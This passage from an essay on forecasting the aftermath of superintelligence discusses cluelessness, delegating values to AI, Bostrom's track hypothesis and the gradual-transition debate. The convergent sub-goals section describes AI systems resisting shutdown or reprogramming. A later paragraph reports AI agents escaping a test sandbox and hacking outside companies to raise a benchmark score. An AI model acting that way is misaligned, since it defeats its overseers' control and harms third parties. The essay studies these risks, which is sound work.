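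The calculation also ignores costs. If A costs more than B, A is worth choosing only if the extra cost is less than 0.02V, and even then the same money or effort might do more good elsewhere. These are the usual difficulties of planning under uncertainty. Ignorance makes planning impossible in principle only if every comparison comes out exactly even, or if nobody can justify a probability such as 51%.

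### Cluelessness

Philosophers have discussed the possibility that no such probability is justified. They use the term *cluelessness* for having no reasonable basis for judging whether an act's distant effects are good or bad on balance. The discussion began in ethics. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman raised cluelessness as an objection to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. As *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* summarizes his argument, people are almost entirely clueless about the actual consequences of what they do. If so, telling them to do whatever has the best consequences doesn't help them much.

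The problem arises even for trivial acts. Stopping to chat with a neighbour gets them home a few minutes later, which may change which child they conceive that night. The child may have descendants for thousands of years, and one of them might be a tyrant or cure a terrible disease. These effects matter far more than whether the neighbour enjoyed the chat, and nobody can predict them.

Hilary Greaves replied to Lenman in *Cluelessness* (2016) by distinguishing simple sources of cluelessness from complex ones. The chat is a simple case. It might lead to a tyrant, but going straight home might just as easily lead to one, and no evidence favours either possibility. It therefore seems reasonable to give the two possibilities equal probability, a rule philosophers call the principle of indifference. The distant effects then cancel out, and people can decide whether to chat based on the effects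 they can foresee. Greaves argues that simple cases are therefore not a problem.

If Greaves is right, the argument from ignorance gives people no reason to feel helpless, which its supporters may not expect. If people can know nothing useful about the aftermath, they have no evidence that any act would make it better or worse than any other act would, so the effects on the aftermath cancel out. People should still choose between acts by their effects before and during the transition, such as whether they prevent a war or cure a disease.

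Complex cases are harder, because people have reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. For example, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued by email in December 1998 about whether to delay superintelligence. Bostrom thought the answer would depend on circumstances, such as the state of nanotechnology, but that people should take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that delay always does some harm, and that circumstances affect only how much. Extra time would let builders find mistakes in their designs, but it would also let other people develop dangerous weapons. There is no reason to think these effects are equally large, so people can't cancel one against the other as they could with the two possible tyrants.

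One way to represent this uncertainty is with a range of probabilities instead of a single one, which philosophers call an *imprecise credence*. Suppose someone can say only that A has between a 45% and a 57% chance of being better than B. Choosing A is then worth between −0.10V and +0.14V, so the person can't say which option is better.

This is different from a tie, where a small bonus for choosing B would make B the better choice. Here a bonus of 0.01V would only shift the range to between −0.11V and +0.13V, and the person would still be unable to decide.

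Not everyone thinks imprecise credences are needed. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying Cluelessness*, notes that some readers doubt whether imprecise credences present people with importantly different decisions from the ones they already face when an act's value is very uncertain. Trammell offers a formal treatment of cluelessness that doesn't depend on such credences, but still concludes that orthodox decision theory can't handle the problem.

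A more sceptical reply is that there is no sharp line between a very uncertain probability and no probability at all. People have to choose anyway, and they do so as if they had some probability in mind. But someone may bet on a horse they know nothing about, and the bet doesn't show that they had a good reason to pick it.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails, which would make cluelessness more of a problem than she believes, even in the simple cases. Williamson (2022), in *On Cluelessness*, rejects the idea that a moral theory is mistaken if it fails to guide action, and suggests treating cluelessness as a problem about knowledge instead. If that is right, some acts may still be better for the aftermath than others. People don't know which, but they may be able to learn more.

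Cluelessness is a serious problem for anyone who wants to influence the distant future, but it isn't specific to superintelligence. It arises even from a chat with a neighbour. Someone who gives up planning for the aftermath because of cluelessness should also give up planning for the distant future of a world without superintelligence, which Vinge thought could be so important. Doing nothing also has distant effects that nobody can foresee, so cluelessness isn't an argument for doing nothing. It is a better argument against spending a great deal on an act justified only by its distant effects when the same money would certainly help people now. The problem is especially pressing for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. *Summary of Cluelessness by Hilary Greaves* points out that they may be less able to do so than they would like, or entirely unable.

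### Superintelligence will sweep everything away

Even a well-chosen act is useless if none of its effects last. Yudkowsky stated the erasure view very strongly in his contribution to Hanson's 1998 collection. He predicted that even if humans survived the singularity, their civilization would not, because too much of it depended on human stupidity. In the December emails, he compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck heading towards everyone. He wrote that people couldn't stop it, though they might manage to get run over while trying to slow it down.

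In the earlier calculation, if the effects of A and B survive the transition with probability q, choosing A is worth 0.02qV instead of 0.02V. In the example with a million lives at stake, a 1% chance that the effects survive reduces the average benefit from 20,000 lives to 200. If the chance is one in a million, the benefit is only 0.02 of a life, and almost any other use of the effort would be better. Planning can therefore be a waste of time even if erasure isn't certain, but only if erasure is very likely for every act that people might consider, and there are at least two kinds of act for which it isn't.

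Some actions affect whether there is an aftermath and who is alive to see it. In the 2007 notes, Vinge described the singularity as the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome for the near future, and said that many catastrophes were also plausible. Preventing a nuclear war that would have killed everyone would affect everything that happened afterwards, even if a superintelligence later abolished every human institution.

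Other actions affect what the superintelligence is like. A superintelligence might abolish governments, money and marriage within a week, but what it put in their place would depend on its goals. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that people would either create the first superintelligences or become them, so people should be able to influence what these minds valued. This influence would matter even more if a superintelligence could sweep away everything else.

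It might also last for a very long time through *lock-in*, in which an early choice or event fixes some feature of the future. A mind powerful enough to replace every existing institution might also be powerful enough to stop anyone from replacing the new ones. If so, q would be close to one for the choices that determined the new institutions.

Lock-in makes planning more important, but it also makes mistakes more dangerous, and bad results may last longer than good ones. A dictator who controlled a superintelligence would probably use it to stay in power, whereas a free society would let later generations change their minds. Suppose act A has a 51% chance of being better than the alternative by an amount V, and a 49% chance of being worse by the same amount. If its good effects have a 10% chance of lasting and its bad effects have an 11% chance, choosing A is worth 0.51 × 0.10V − 0.49 ×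 0.11V, or about −0.003V, even though A is more likely than not to be the better act at the time. A planner therefore has to consider how long each effect would last as well as how likely it is.

### Wiser minds will decide better

In his 1998 essay for Hanson's collection, Yudkowsky also gave a reason for not wanting to control the outcome. He said he couldn't work out the ultimate good himself, so he would pursue greater intelligence as an interim goal. He thought superintelligences would be better than people at discovering what is good, more likely to act on it and better able to bring it about. He warned readers that he put the singularity before humanity.

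Bostrom objected in the December emails that superintelligence might not make a mind moral, since some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognize what is good, but said that whether it would be motivated to act on it was a different question. He wanted designers to build in strong moral motives, including a high value on human survival.

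Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to give an AI a particular set of answers, and preferred to program it to look for correct ones. He imagined an AI that highly valued human survival but defined "human" too rigidly. It might keep people alive for an unimaginably long time and forbid them to change themselves even enough to relieve their boredom. This is a good reason to be careful about the values one builds into a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence without built-in values would be safe.

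Yudkowsky later abandoned this position. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he reconstructed the argument from memory and dated it to 1997. It went roughly as follows.

1. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero, so this possibility makes no difference to any decision.
2. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
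3. Humans are still arguing about what it is, so the question is probably too difficult for them.
4. A superintelligence could find the answer and would act on it.
5. Therefore creating a superintelligence is the right thing to do.

Yudkowsky decided that he had made a hidden assumption about morality at step 4. He had thought of "should" as something that would compel any mind that worked it out, and had assumed that people mean the same thing when they call an act right. Bostrom had questioned the same assumption. Without it, the argument also leaves out the possibility that some things matter a great deal to people even though no amount of reasoning would make every possible mind care about them. In that case, a superintelligence could answer every factual question correctly and still destroy everything that people value.

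By 2001 Yudkowsky was treating benevolence as something that designers would have to produce, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he gave an example of how a design could go wrong. Programmers might label pictures of smiling people as valuable and train an AI on them. At first the AI would make people smile, and the method would seem to work. Once it was intelligent enough, it might instead fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces, so greater intelligence would not prevent the failure and might even make it possible.

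Even the original argument for delegation required people to act. Yudkowsky wanted them to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, which was a very ambitious plan. After he changed his mind, he needed a different plan, because people would have to decide what kind of mind to build before they could safely leave anything to it.

### Decisions that cannot wait

A more modest version of the delegation view takes account of this problem. Its supporters accept that people must work on alignment, which means making sure an AI system pursues the goals its designers intend, but they think everything else can wait. They reason that if the first superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their other problems.

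MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, agree that it is often sensible to leave a problem for superintelligence to solve, but argue that this isn't always possible. One reason is that some problems will arrive too early. For example, AI that can help design biological weapons might exist before an aligned superintelligence that could defend people against them.

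Other opportunities may disappear before superintelligence can help anyone use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement to share power once AI can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. Countries might sign while none of them knows who will be ahead, but a country with a decisive lead would have much less reason to do so. The first rules about who owns resources in space, or what rights digital minds have, may also set precedents that are hard to change once powerful groups depend on them. These are possible routes to lock-in, after which even good advice would be of little use.

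Institutions are also slow to change, so people have to start preparing them early. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty by imagining that all the scientific, technological and political developments between 1925 and 2025 had happened in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to speed up technology much more than it speeds up people. A closer comparison might therefore be a century of ordinary length in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

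Superintelligent advisers could help a great deal, but people would still need time to understand their advice, and institutions would still have to follow their own procedures. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may have been partly because the FDA had to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. A government could avoid such delays by letting an AI make the decisions, but that would give the AI a great deal of power, and people might not be able to take it back if this turned out to be a mistake.

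People can also influence how much superintelligence helps them by making it available sooner, improving the help it gives or changing who has access to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI, and building AI tools now that improve collective decisions. They also want data centres and important parts of the semiconductor supply chain spread across democratic countries, to prevent a small group from taking control. People can take these measures without a detailed picture of the aftermath, though they need some judgements about it, such as that a world in which one group holds all the power would probably be worse than one in which many groups share it.

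MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their list of problems is incomplete and that the technologies nobody has imagined yet may outnumber the ones they discuss. In their imaginary decade from 1925 to 1935, many of the most important developments would have surprised even people who had tried hard to predict them, though they think the world could still have prepared in some ways.

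## The case that much of it can be foreseen

The measures that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend all depend on some judgement about what the aftermath could be like. Several participants in the 1998 exchange that Hanson organised thought such judgements were possible. They thought people already knew a good deal about minds in general, about the motives of those who might build a superintelligence, and about what physics forbids, though they didn't claim to know what a superintelligence would invent or how it would feel to live in its world.

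### Fog instead of a wall

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, argued that people can make a useful prediction whenever they have reason to give different probabilities to different outcomes. A few predictions are nearly certain, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow, but most are not. Nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but the information available beforehand justified a very high probability that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole. By Nielsen's standard, the strong form of the incomprehensibility claim holds only if a world full of computers is no more probable than one in which the superintelligence has abolished electricity and taken up farming with oxen.

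Hanson disagreed with Vinge's image of an opaque wall. He saw no sharp horizon, only a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He accepted that new kinds of minds might thicken the fog. But if the view fades gradually, the near future is easier to foresee than the distant future, and forecasting is still worthwhile, which it would not be if the future were completely hidden.

Another commentator, Mitchell Porter, proposed collecting every scenario that anyone had described, including those without a singularity, and finding the assumptions on which they differ. Each assumption becomes a question, and each possible set of answers becomes a cell in a table. An empty cell is a scenario that nobody has thought through yet. The table grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 cells. Vinge liked the idea, though he remarked that some scenario work is powerful because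 it concentrates on three or four cases and a few wild cards. He didn't know what the future held, but he thought that plausible scenarios could help people decide which symptoms to watch for and which strategies were safest. Scenarios couldn't help in this way if nobody could know anything about the future.

A table of scenarios doesn't show how likely each one is, so a forecaster also needs evidence that favours some scenarios over others. Porter later illustrated this with a joke at the end of the email discussion by Finney and colleagues. He announced that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. By this method he concluded, among other things, that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible and that it would not expand in all directions at almost the speed of light.

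### Understanding other minds in outline

Hanson thought Vinge's goldfish analogy wrongly assumed that no creature can understand a much more intelligent one. Goldfish don't understand people because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly. The best theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. Humans are general systems. Hanson thought some computer programs were too, even though they were otherwise very stupid, because they could take in almost anything explained in enough detail. If he is right, a mind that can think abstractly and knows enough about minds can understand the general nature of a cleverer one.

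The Technium, a blog about technology, also rejects the idea of intelligence as a ladder. It compares the kinds of thinking that make up an intelligence to the instruments in a symphony, which differ in pitch and melody as well as in loudness. So a mind could be far better than a human's in some respects and ordinary in others. But this doesn't rule out a mind that is better in every respect. Computers also have many separate qualities, and a new laptop is better than one from 1985 in practically all of them.

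An email headed *Incomprehensible Minds* cites a complaint by older researchers in the sciences of mind that each generation reinvents the same concepts under new names. We would expect this if researchers had already found most of the important concepts. Believers in incomprehensible minds would have to say instead that the most important concepts are beyond human reach and that researchers keep rediscovering the others. The complaint is weak evidence either way, because a field may also repeat itself when young researchers don't read old papers.

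Hanson accepted that people might need new concepts to understand the most capable new minds, but he saw little reason to think that humans couldn't be taught those concepts or develop them themselves. He gave the example of quantum computers, which researchers had learned a great deal about in just a few years of serious work. He also argued against Vinge using Vinge's own novel, *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Its Tines are doglike creatures that are not very bright individually but form one intelligent person as a pack. Vinge invented them using concepts of mind that people already have, and his readers can follow what the Tines do and why.

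Damien Sullivan went further than Hanson and appealed to the theory of computation. A *universal Turing machine* is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation another computer can, given enough time and memory. A patient person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same. In *Re: The Singularity*, Sullivan argued that people who expect intelligent machines already assume that a computer can do whatever a brain does. "If the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer," he wrote. He found it slightly incoherent for the same people to assume that such a machine could improve itself into something humans are intrinsically unable to understand.

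In an older essay, which Hanson included among the comments on Vinge, Sullivan compared the gap between human and superhuman minds to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. He thought a difference in kind would be more like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and that believing in such a gap above humans was purely a matter of faith. He also tried to imagine what a greater mind might find obvious. Dogs probably have a built-in sense of number, but they can't reason beyond it. People have one too, and by reasoning they have developed a theory of infinite numbers. A mind born with an instinctive grasp of infinite numbers would need much less study to reach the same mathematics.

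But "enough time" can be very long. The fastest supercomputers carry out about 10¹⁸ simple operations a second. A person who checked one operation every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 billion years to follow a single second of the machine's work, which is more than twice the age of the universe. A billion people who divided the work perfectly would still need 32 years.

Someone can also follow every step of a computation without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a person could carry out by hand all the instructions of a program that answers questions in Chinese and still not know any Chinese. People understand complicated things mainly through summaries. A good chess player can see that a program is attacking the king without following its individual operations, and this description is useful because it leaves out almost everything. Sullivan's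 argument shows that humans could in principle carry out any computation a superintelligence does, but not that there is always a summary short enough for a human to use. Sullivan admitted that if there were thoughts he couldn't comprehend, he might never find out that he was wrong.

People can work together to understand things. Hanson thought there might be a limit to the complexity that one person can handle, but none for humanity as a whole, since groups already manage systems that no member fully understands. Nielsen later described a chess game that Kasparov played against a "World Team" on the internet. No one on the team was as strong as Kasparov, and the average member was vastly weaker. Much of the team's discussion was public, and Kasparov made extensive use of it to follow the thinking behind the team's moves. Kasparov won, but Nielsen calls the game one of the strongest in history.

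The team had about a day for each move, which is more time than a crisis usually allows. People can also pool their work easily in chess, because anyone can suggest a move and others can check it on a board. It might be harder to combine different people's partial understandings of a superhuman mind, especially if someone had to make a decision based on the whole.

Hanson conceded to Vinge that higher technology might allow ways of thinking radically different from human ones. Vinge's disagreement with Sullivan was narrower than it looked. Sullivan had written his essay against Yudkowsky, who believed that superhuman minds could work out why anything exists. Vinge replied that he didn't expect superhumans to discover first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers, although such feats no longer seemed starkly impossible to him. His argument therefore didn't require them to have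 powers beyond computation, since humans might be in trouble even if superhuman minds were only faster and bigger computers.

### Moves and results

People may be able to foresee what a mind will achieve without understanding how it thinks. The beginner who is nearly certain to lose to Deep Blue is one example, and the rating system that chess players use makes it possible to put numbers on it. If one player has a rating d points higher than another, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

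expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

| Rating lead | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

In 100 games against someone rated 800 points higher, the weaker player should expect to score about one point in total, but would have no hope of predicting the moves of any game. Even if the player could guess each of the opponent's moves correctly half the time, which is generous, the chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game would be 0.5⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion. A wider gap in skill makes the result more certain without making the moves any easier to guess.

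Yudkowsky found the same pattern in everyday life. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may not know the city well enough to guess a single turn, but they can be confident that they will arrive at the airport. If the friend lived in another part of the city, every turn might be different, but the prediction would be the same. The thing being predicted doesn't have to be intelligent. A person who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict next week's room temperature without knowing when the weather will make the heating come on, because the thermostat does whatever brings the room back to 20°C.

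Being unable to guess the moves doesn't make the result predictable, though. In his October 2008 essay *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky imagined assigning a probability to each of Kasparov's possible moves and having a computer choose its moves at random with those probabilities. Suppose that in every position he can narrow the choice to ten moves but can't tell which is best, so he gives each a 10% chance. His probabilities may be perfectly calibrated, meaning that Kasparov plays the moves he rates at 10% about 10% of the time. But if one of the ten is a blunder that Kasparov would notice and Yudkowsky wouldn't, the computer will blunder once every ten moves on average. Its chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

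Yudkowsky finds Kasparov and the computer equally hard to predict from move to move, but he should bet on Kasparov and against the computer because he knows Kasparov is trying to win and is very good at it. A surprising move from Kasparov should make Yudkowsky more confident that Kasparov will win, while a surprising move from the computer is probably a mistake.

Chess makes this kind of prediction unusually easy because everyone knows that the players want to win. A passenger who doesn't know whether the driver is a friend or a kidnapper can't predict where the car will end up, however skilful the driver is. If people don't know what a superintelligence wants, they can infer from its ability only that it will probably achieve its goals.

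Skill also has to make a difference to the result. A genius can't beat a sensible ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because either player can force a draw. Similarly, some things a superintelligence might want could be impossible. And if two superintelligences had opposite goals and equal abilities, the formula would give each an expected score of 0.50, which wouldn't help us predict which one would prevail.

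Even a correct prediction may leave out what people most want to know. A chess rating formula can estimate who will win a match, which is what spectators care about, but it can't predict which pieces will still be on the board at the end. People living through the transition would be more like the pieces than the spectators, and would want to know what will happen to them.

### From the makers' values to the aftermath

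If superintelligences are able enough to achieve their goals, the aftermath of the singularity depends largely on what the first ones want. Bostrom based his 1998 reply to Vinge on this idea. He argued that people can influence the values of these minds. If so, and if advanced technology lets the minds make the world fit those values, one might be able to predict the aftermath by working out what the builders of the first superintelligence will value.

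He developed this into the *track hypothesis*. For every value that somebody might plausibly build into a superintelligence, some arrangement of the world contains as much of that value as possible. Bostrom called this arrangement an attractor. Once events were on the track towards an attractor, they would inevitably reach it. If pleasure were the dominant value, for example, matter throughout the colonised part of space would be rearranged, gradually or perhaps very quickly, to produce as much pleasure as possible. Even forecasters who didn't know which value would dominate could draw up a fairly short list of possible attractors and expect the world to end up at one of them.

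Bostrom recognized that this would leave a lot unknown. It might be very hard to compute which physical structure produces the most pleasure, and even with the answer, people might be unable to imagine what the bliss would feel like. He accepted that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, but said this did not prevent useful predictions about how they would behave and even how they would think. The goldfish analogy does not distinguish between imagining another being's experiences and predicting its behavior. A doctor who has never had a migraine, for example, can still predict that a patient with one will want to lie down in a dark room.

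The weakest part of Bostrom's argument is the step from the makers' values to the machine's. In 1998 he thought that a superintelligence would acquire unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake. He found a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anybody would build one. Yudkowsky's later example of the molecular smiley faces suggests that people might build such a machine while trying to build something else. If mistakes like this are likely, forecasts based on the makers' values will be wrong in the cases where people most need a warning. The track hypothesis also assumes that one value wins. Several superintelligences with different values might instead reach a compromise, and the result might not be the best possible world by anybody's standards.

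In the seventh chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set out a more cautious version with three grounds for prediction. The first is design. If designers can give a system a goal that stays fixed, people can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that it will do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. The second is inheritance, since a mind copied from a human brain may keep that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. The first two grounds require some knowledge of the system's final goal, or at least of its origins.

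The third ground is that some intermediate aims, which this report calls *convergent sub-goals*, are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom listed five of them.

- staying in existence
- keeping one's present goals
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

A machine with the goal of making park benches will make fewer of them if someone switches it off or reprograms it to make chairs. It will make more if it is smarter and has better tools and more material. The same is true of a machine with the goal of curing diseases, so at first the two might behave very similarly. A forecaster who couldn't tell them apart could still expect both to resist being switched off, unless their designers had found a way to prevent that resistance.

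Bostrom used the same reasoning in 1998 to predict that a superintelligence would start colonising space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, since nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. He therefore disagreed with Vinge's suggestion that people have seen no sign of alien civilizations because these are too weird to interact with. If other civilizations had produced superintelligences long ago and near enough, the results should have reached us by now. In his reply to another commentator, Vinge wrote that the silence would be better explained if intelligence tends to destroy itself. But civilizations may simply be very rare, so the lack of any sign of them does little to test Bostrom's prediction.

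Convergent sub-goals have exceptions. A system with a small, finite task may have no use for another planet's resources, and one that expects its successor to finish the job may have no reason to avoid being replaced. Bostrom also warned that knowing a system's sub-goals doesn't make its actions easy to predict, because it might pursue them in ways nobody has thought of, possibly using undiscovered physical effects. Experiments are needed to show whether actual AI systems pursue goals consistently enough for the argument to apply. People also need to know whether a machine that seeks resources would leave some for them, and that depends on its final goal.

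Bostrom added that if many independent agents were competing after the transition, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. Yudkowsky was not convinced that there would be limited resources, conflicting goals or even more than one agent, and without these economists have little to study. In the discussion by Finney and colleagues, he parodied the debate in the style of the King James Bible. In the parody, the mathematician Vinge saw a singularity in which models break down, while the economist Hanson saw a revolution that would proceed at a rapid but knowable pace, like all the others. Yudkowsky included himself as a "cognitive engineer" who loved intelligence and so exalted the singularity above all else.

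The parody is a fair warning that forecasters tend to find their own subject in the future. Readers can guard against this more easily when forecasters state their assumptions. For example, they can check whether an economist's forecast would still hold if there were only one agent. If it wouldn't, they know to discard it in that case.

### Limits that bind any mind

Some facts about the world after the singularity will be true whatever anyone wants. Nielsen used the name "Defeatist Hypothesis" for the view that any technology the laws of physics allow would then become possible, so there was no point in making predictions. He replied that even if all those technologies did become possible, people would still have plenty to do, because they don't understand very well what the laws of physics allow.

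His first example was Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905. It implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past. There is no evidence that this can happen and good reasons to think it can't, so faster-than-light communication is very probably impossible. A question sent from Earth to Mars must therefore wait at least 6 to 45 minutes or so for an answer, depending on where the planets are, and a question sent to the nearest star must wait more than eight years. A superintelligence spread over several stars couldn't think quickly as a whole. Its parts would have to make most of their decisions by themselves, and might come to disagree.

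People can also find new limits in old theories. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. The proof used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Engineers have since used this limit to send secret keys as quantum states. An eavesdropper, even a superintelligent one, can't copy these states without risking detection, though it might be able to persuade the recipient to reveal the key.

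Nielsen took another example from computer science. In the *circuit value problem*, a computer receives a diagram of a logic circuit and its inputs, and must find the output. This is easy, because the computer can work through the circuit one gate at a time. In the *succinct* version, the computer receives a short set of rules describing the circuit instead of the full diagram. If the rules number each gate with 100 binary digits, the circuit can have 2¹⁰⁰ gates, or about 10³⁰. A machine that worked through 10¹⁸ gates a second would take roughly 40,000 years, and each additional digit would double the time.

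Computer scientists have proved that no shortcut lets an ordinary computer solve this problem efficiently in general. Nielsen wrote that they had proved the same for quantum computers, but this seems too strong. Most researchers expect quantum computers to fail too, but nobody has proved that they must. Nielsen also pointed out that many basic questions of this kind were still open, and thought people would learn more about what a superintelligence could and couldn't do by answering them.

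Vinge accepted that these were good examples. He recalled that he, or perhaps one of his characters, had once claimed that after the singularity people could attain any goal that a human could state and objectively measure. Nielsen had shown that some clear goals would remain out of reach, though Vinge still thought that extreme successes were possible. He was more sceptical when the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford said that even those who passed through the singularity would have to fight the tough laws of the universe. Vinge replied that some apparently immutable barriers might be human misconceptions. Scientists have made this kind of mistake before, as when nineteenth-century chemists were sure that one element could never turn into another. Mathematical limits are safer because a new discovery about the world can't refute a correct proof, although it may show that the proof doesn't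 apply to a real machine.

We can't infer much about society from either kind of limit. Nobody can use the fact that nothing travels faster than light to predict whether there will be elections, wages or even people. Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, because twentieth-century science had shown how hard they are to forecast even in the existing society.

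Nielsen also thought that parts of human life might stay foreseeable because a superintelligence might take no interest in them. Very intelligent beings don't always want to run everything, and he gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can both be called dominant on Earth because they mostly don't compete for the same things. If superintelligent machines occupied a niche that people don't use, some areas of human life might go on much as before and be no harder to predict.

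Vinge found the comparison with bacteria interesting and agreed that humans have not dominated them. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, and that people might not recognise them as intelligent and might take them for a force of nature. But he feared that second- and third-rate superhumans would still be stuck in the same places as humans. The comparison is also optimistic, because bacteria breed in minutes or hours and can live almost anywhere. Gorillas reproduce slowly and need a particular kind of forest, and they have done much worse alongside humans, who mostly had nothing against them and only wanted the land.

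## The case for preparing for gradual change

Even if people can foresee parts of the aftermath, they still have to decide what kind of transition to prepare for. Several writers recommend preparing for a gradual one, but for different reasons. The *likelihood argument* is that change will probably be gradual whatever anyone does. The *leverage argument* is that preparation does the most good when people have time to use it, so people should concentrate on a gradual transition even if a sudden one is more likely. The *pacing argument* is that people should make the transition gradual by slowing AI development. Anyone convinced by the likelihood argument has little reason to accept the pacing argument, and many who want to slow AI down fear that change will otherwise be sudden.

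### Why change might be gradual anyway

The philosopher Max More made the likelihood argument in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He expected somebody to build a machine of human-level intelligence, but he doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow or that it would transform the world within weeks.

More pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and haven't used it to make themselves much smarter. A machine that thought like a human but faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. A large community of researchers can already do a great deal of thinking by dividing it up, so speed would add little without better ideas about intelligence.

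In the same exchange, Hanson questioned the arithmetic behind a rapid intelligence explosion. Suppose a machine takes a week to make itself 1% smarter, each 1% gain lets it work 1% faster, and every improvement is as hard as the first. The second improvement then takes 1/1.01 weeks and the third takes 1/1.01² weeks. The time needed for infinitely many improvements is

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 weeks,

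so the machine would become infinitely intelligent in slightly less than two years. Hanson objected that people usually make the easiest improvements first. If each improvement is 1% harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra intelligence. Every improvement then takes a week, and the machine's intelligence doubles about every 70 weeks. If each is 2% harder, the first doubling takes about 100 weeks and the next about 200. Nobody knows how fast the difficulty would really rise, but Hanson had some evidence that it does. Chip designers had used better and better computers for decades without making chips improve any faster, because the chips had become harder to design.

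Max More thought the effects would be gradual even if superintelligence itself came suddenly. To change the world, a superintelligence would need money, factories and the cooperation of people and companies, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved. He therefore expected a "Surge" instead of a singularity. He made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology, where a superintelligence could make physical changes without waiting for anyone.

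The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a similar argument in much more detail in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limits. Electricity had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines. AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let them make millions of mistakes on real roads.

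For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They say this would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, since both benefits and risks come mainly from using AI in the world. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, and they see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them, so they aren't describing a gradual transition to superintelligence. They don't claim to know what comes after the world they describe. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. Their forecast is closer to a no-singularity scenario, so a reader who expects superintelligence can't simply adopt their confidence that humans will stay in control.

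A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual "at first" but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Change that starts slowly can still speed up. If AI did 0.1% of all work and its share doubled every year, it would take seven years to reach about 13% and only three more to reach 100%.

AI can also do harm before anyone adopts it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked testing environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. This is direct evidence against the idea that the risks come mainly from deployment, since OpenAI was still testing the agents. It is much weaker evidence against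 slow economic change, because reorganising a hospital, unlike breaking into a computer system, requires the cooperation of nearly everyone who works there.

### Where preparation does the most good

The leverage argument doesn't depend on any of these forecasts. In a talk in September 2005, Vinge said that a hard takeoff might have no more warning signs than an earthquake, and was quite possibly "beyond any rational planning". In another talk that year, at a conference of the computing association USENIX, Vinge (2005) said that a soft takeoff might leave time to plan and to build goodwill with the new minds. In 1998 he had ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely case. Someone who thinks a hard takeoff is more likely, but that planning would help only in a soft one, could reasonably spend most of their effort preparing for a soft takeoff.

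A planner can compare preparing for a sudden transition with preparing for a gradual one by multiplying the probability of each transition by how much good a unit of effort would do if it happened. The numbers in this example are invented. In the first case there is a 30% chance of a sudden transition, a 50% chance of a gradual one, and a 20% chance that superintelligence never arrives.

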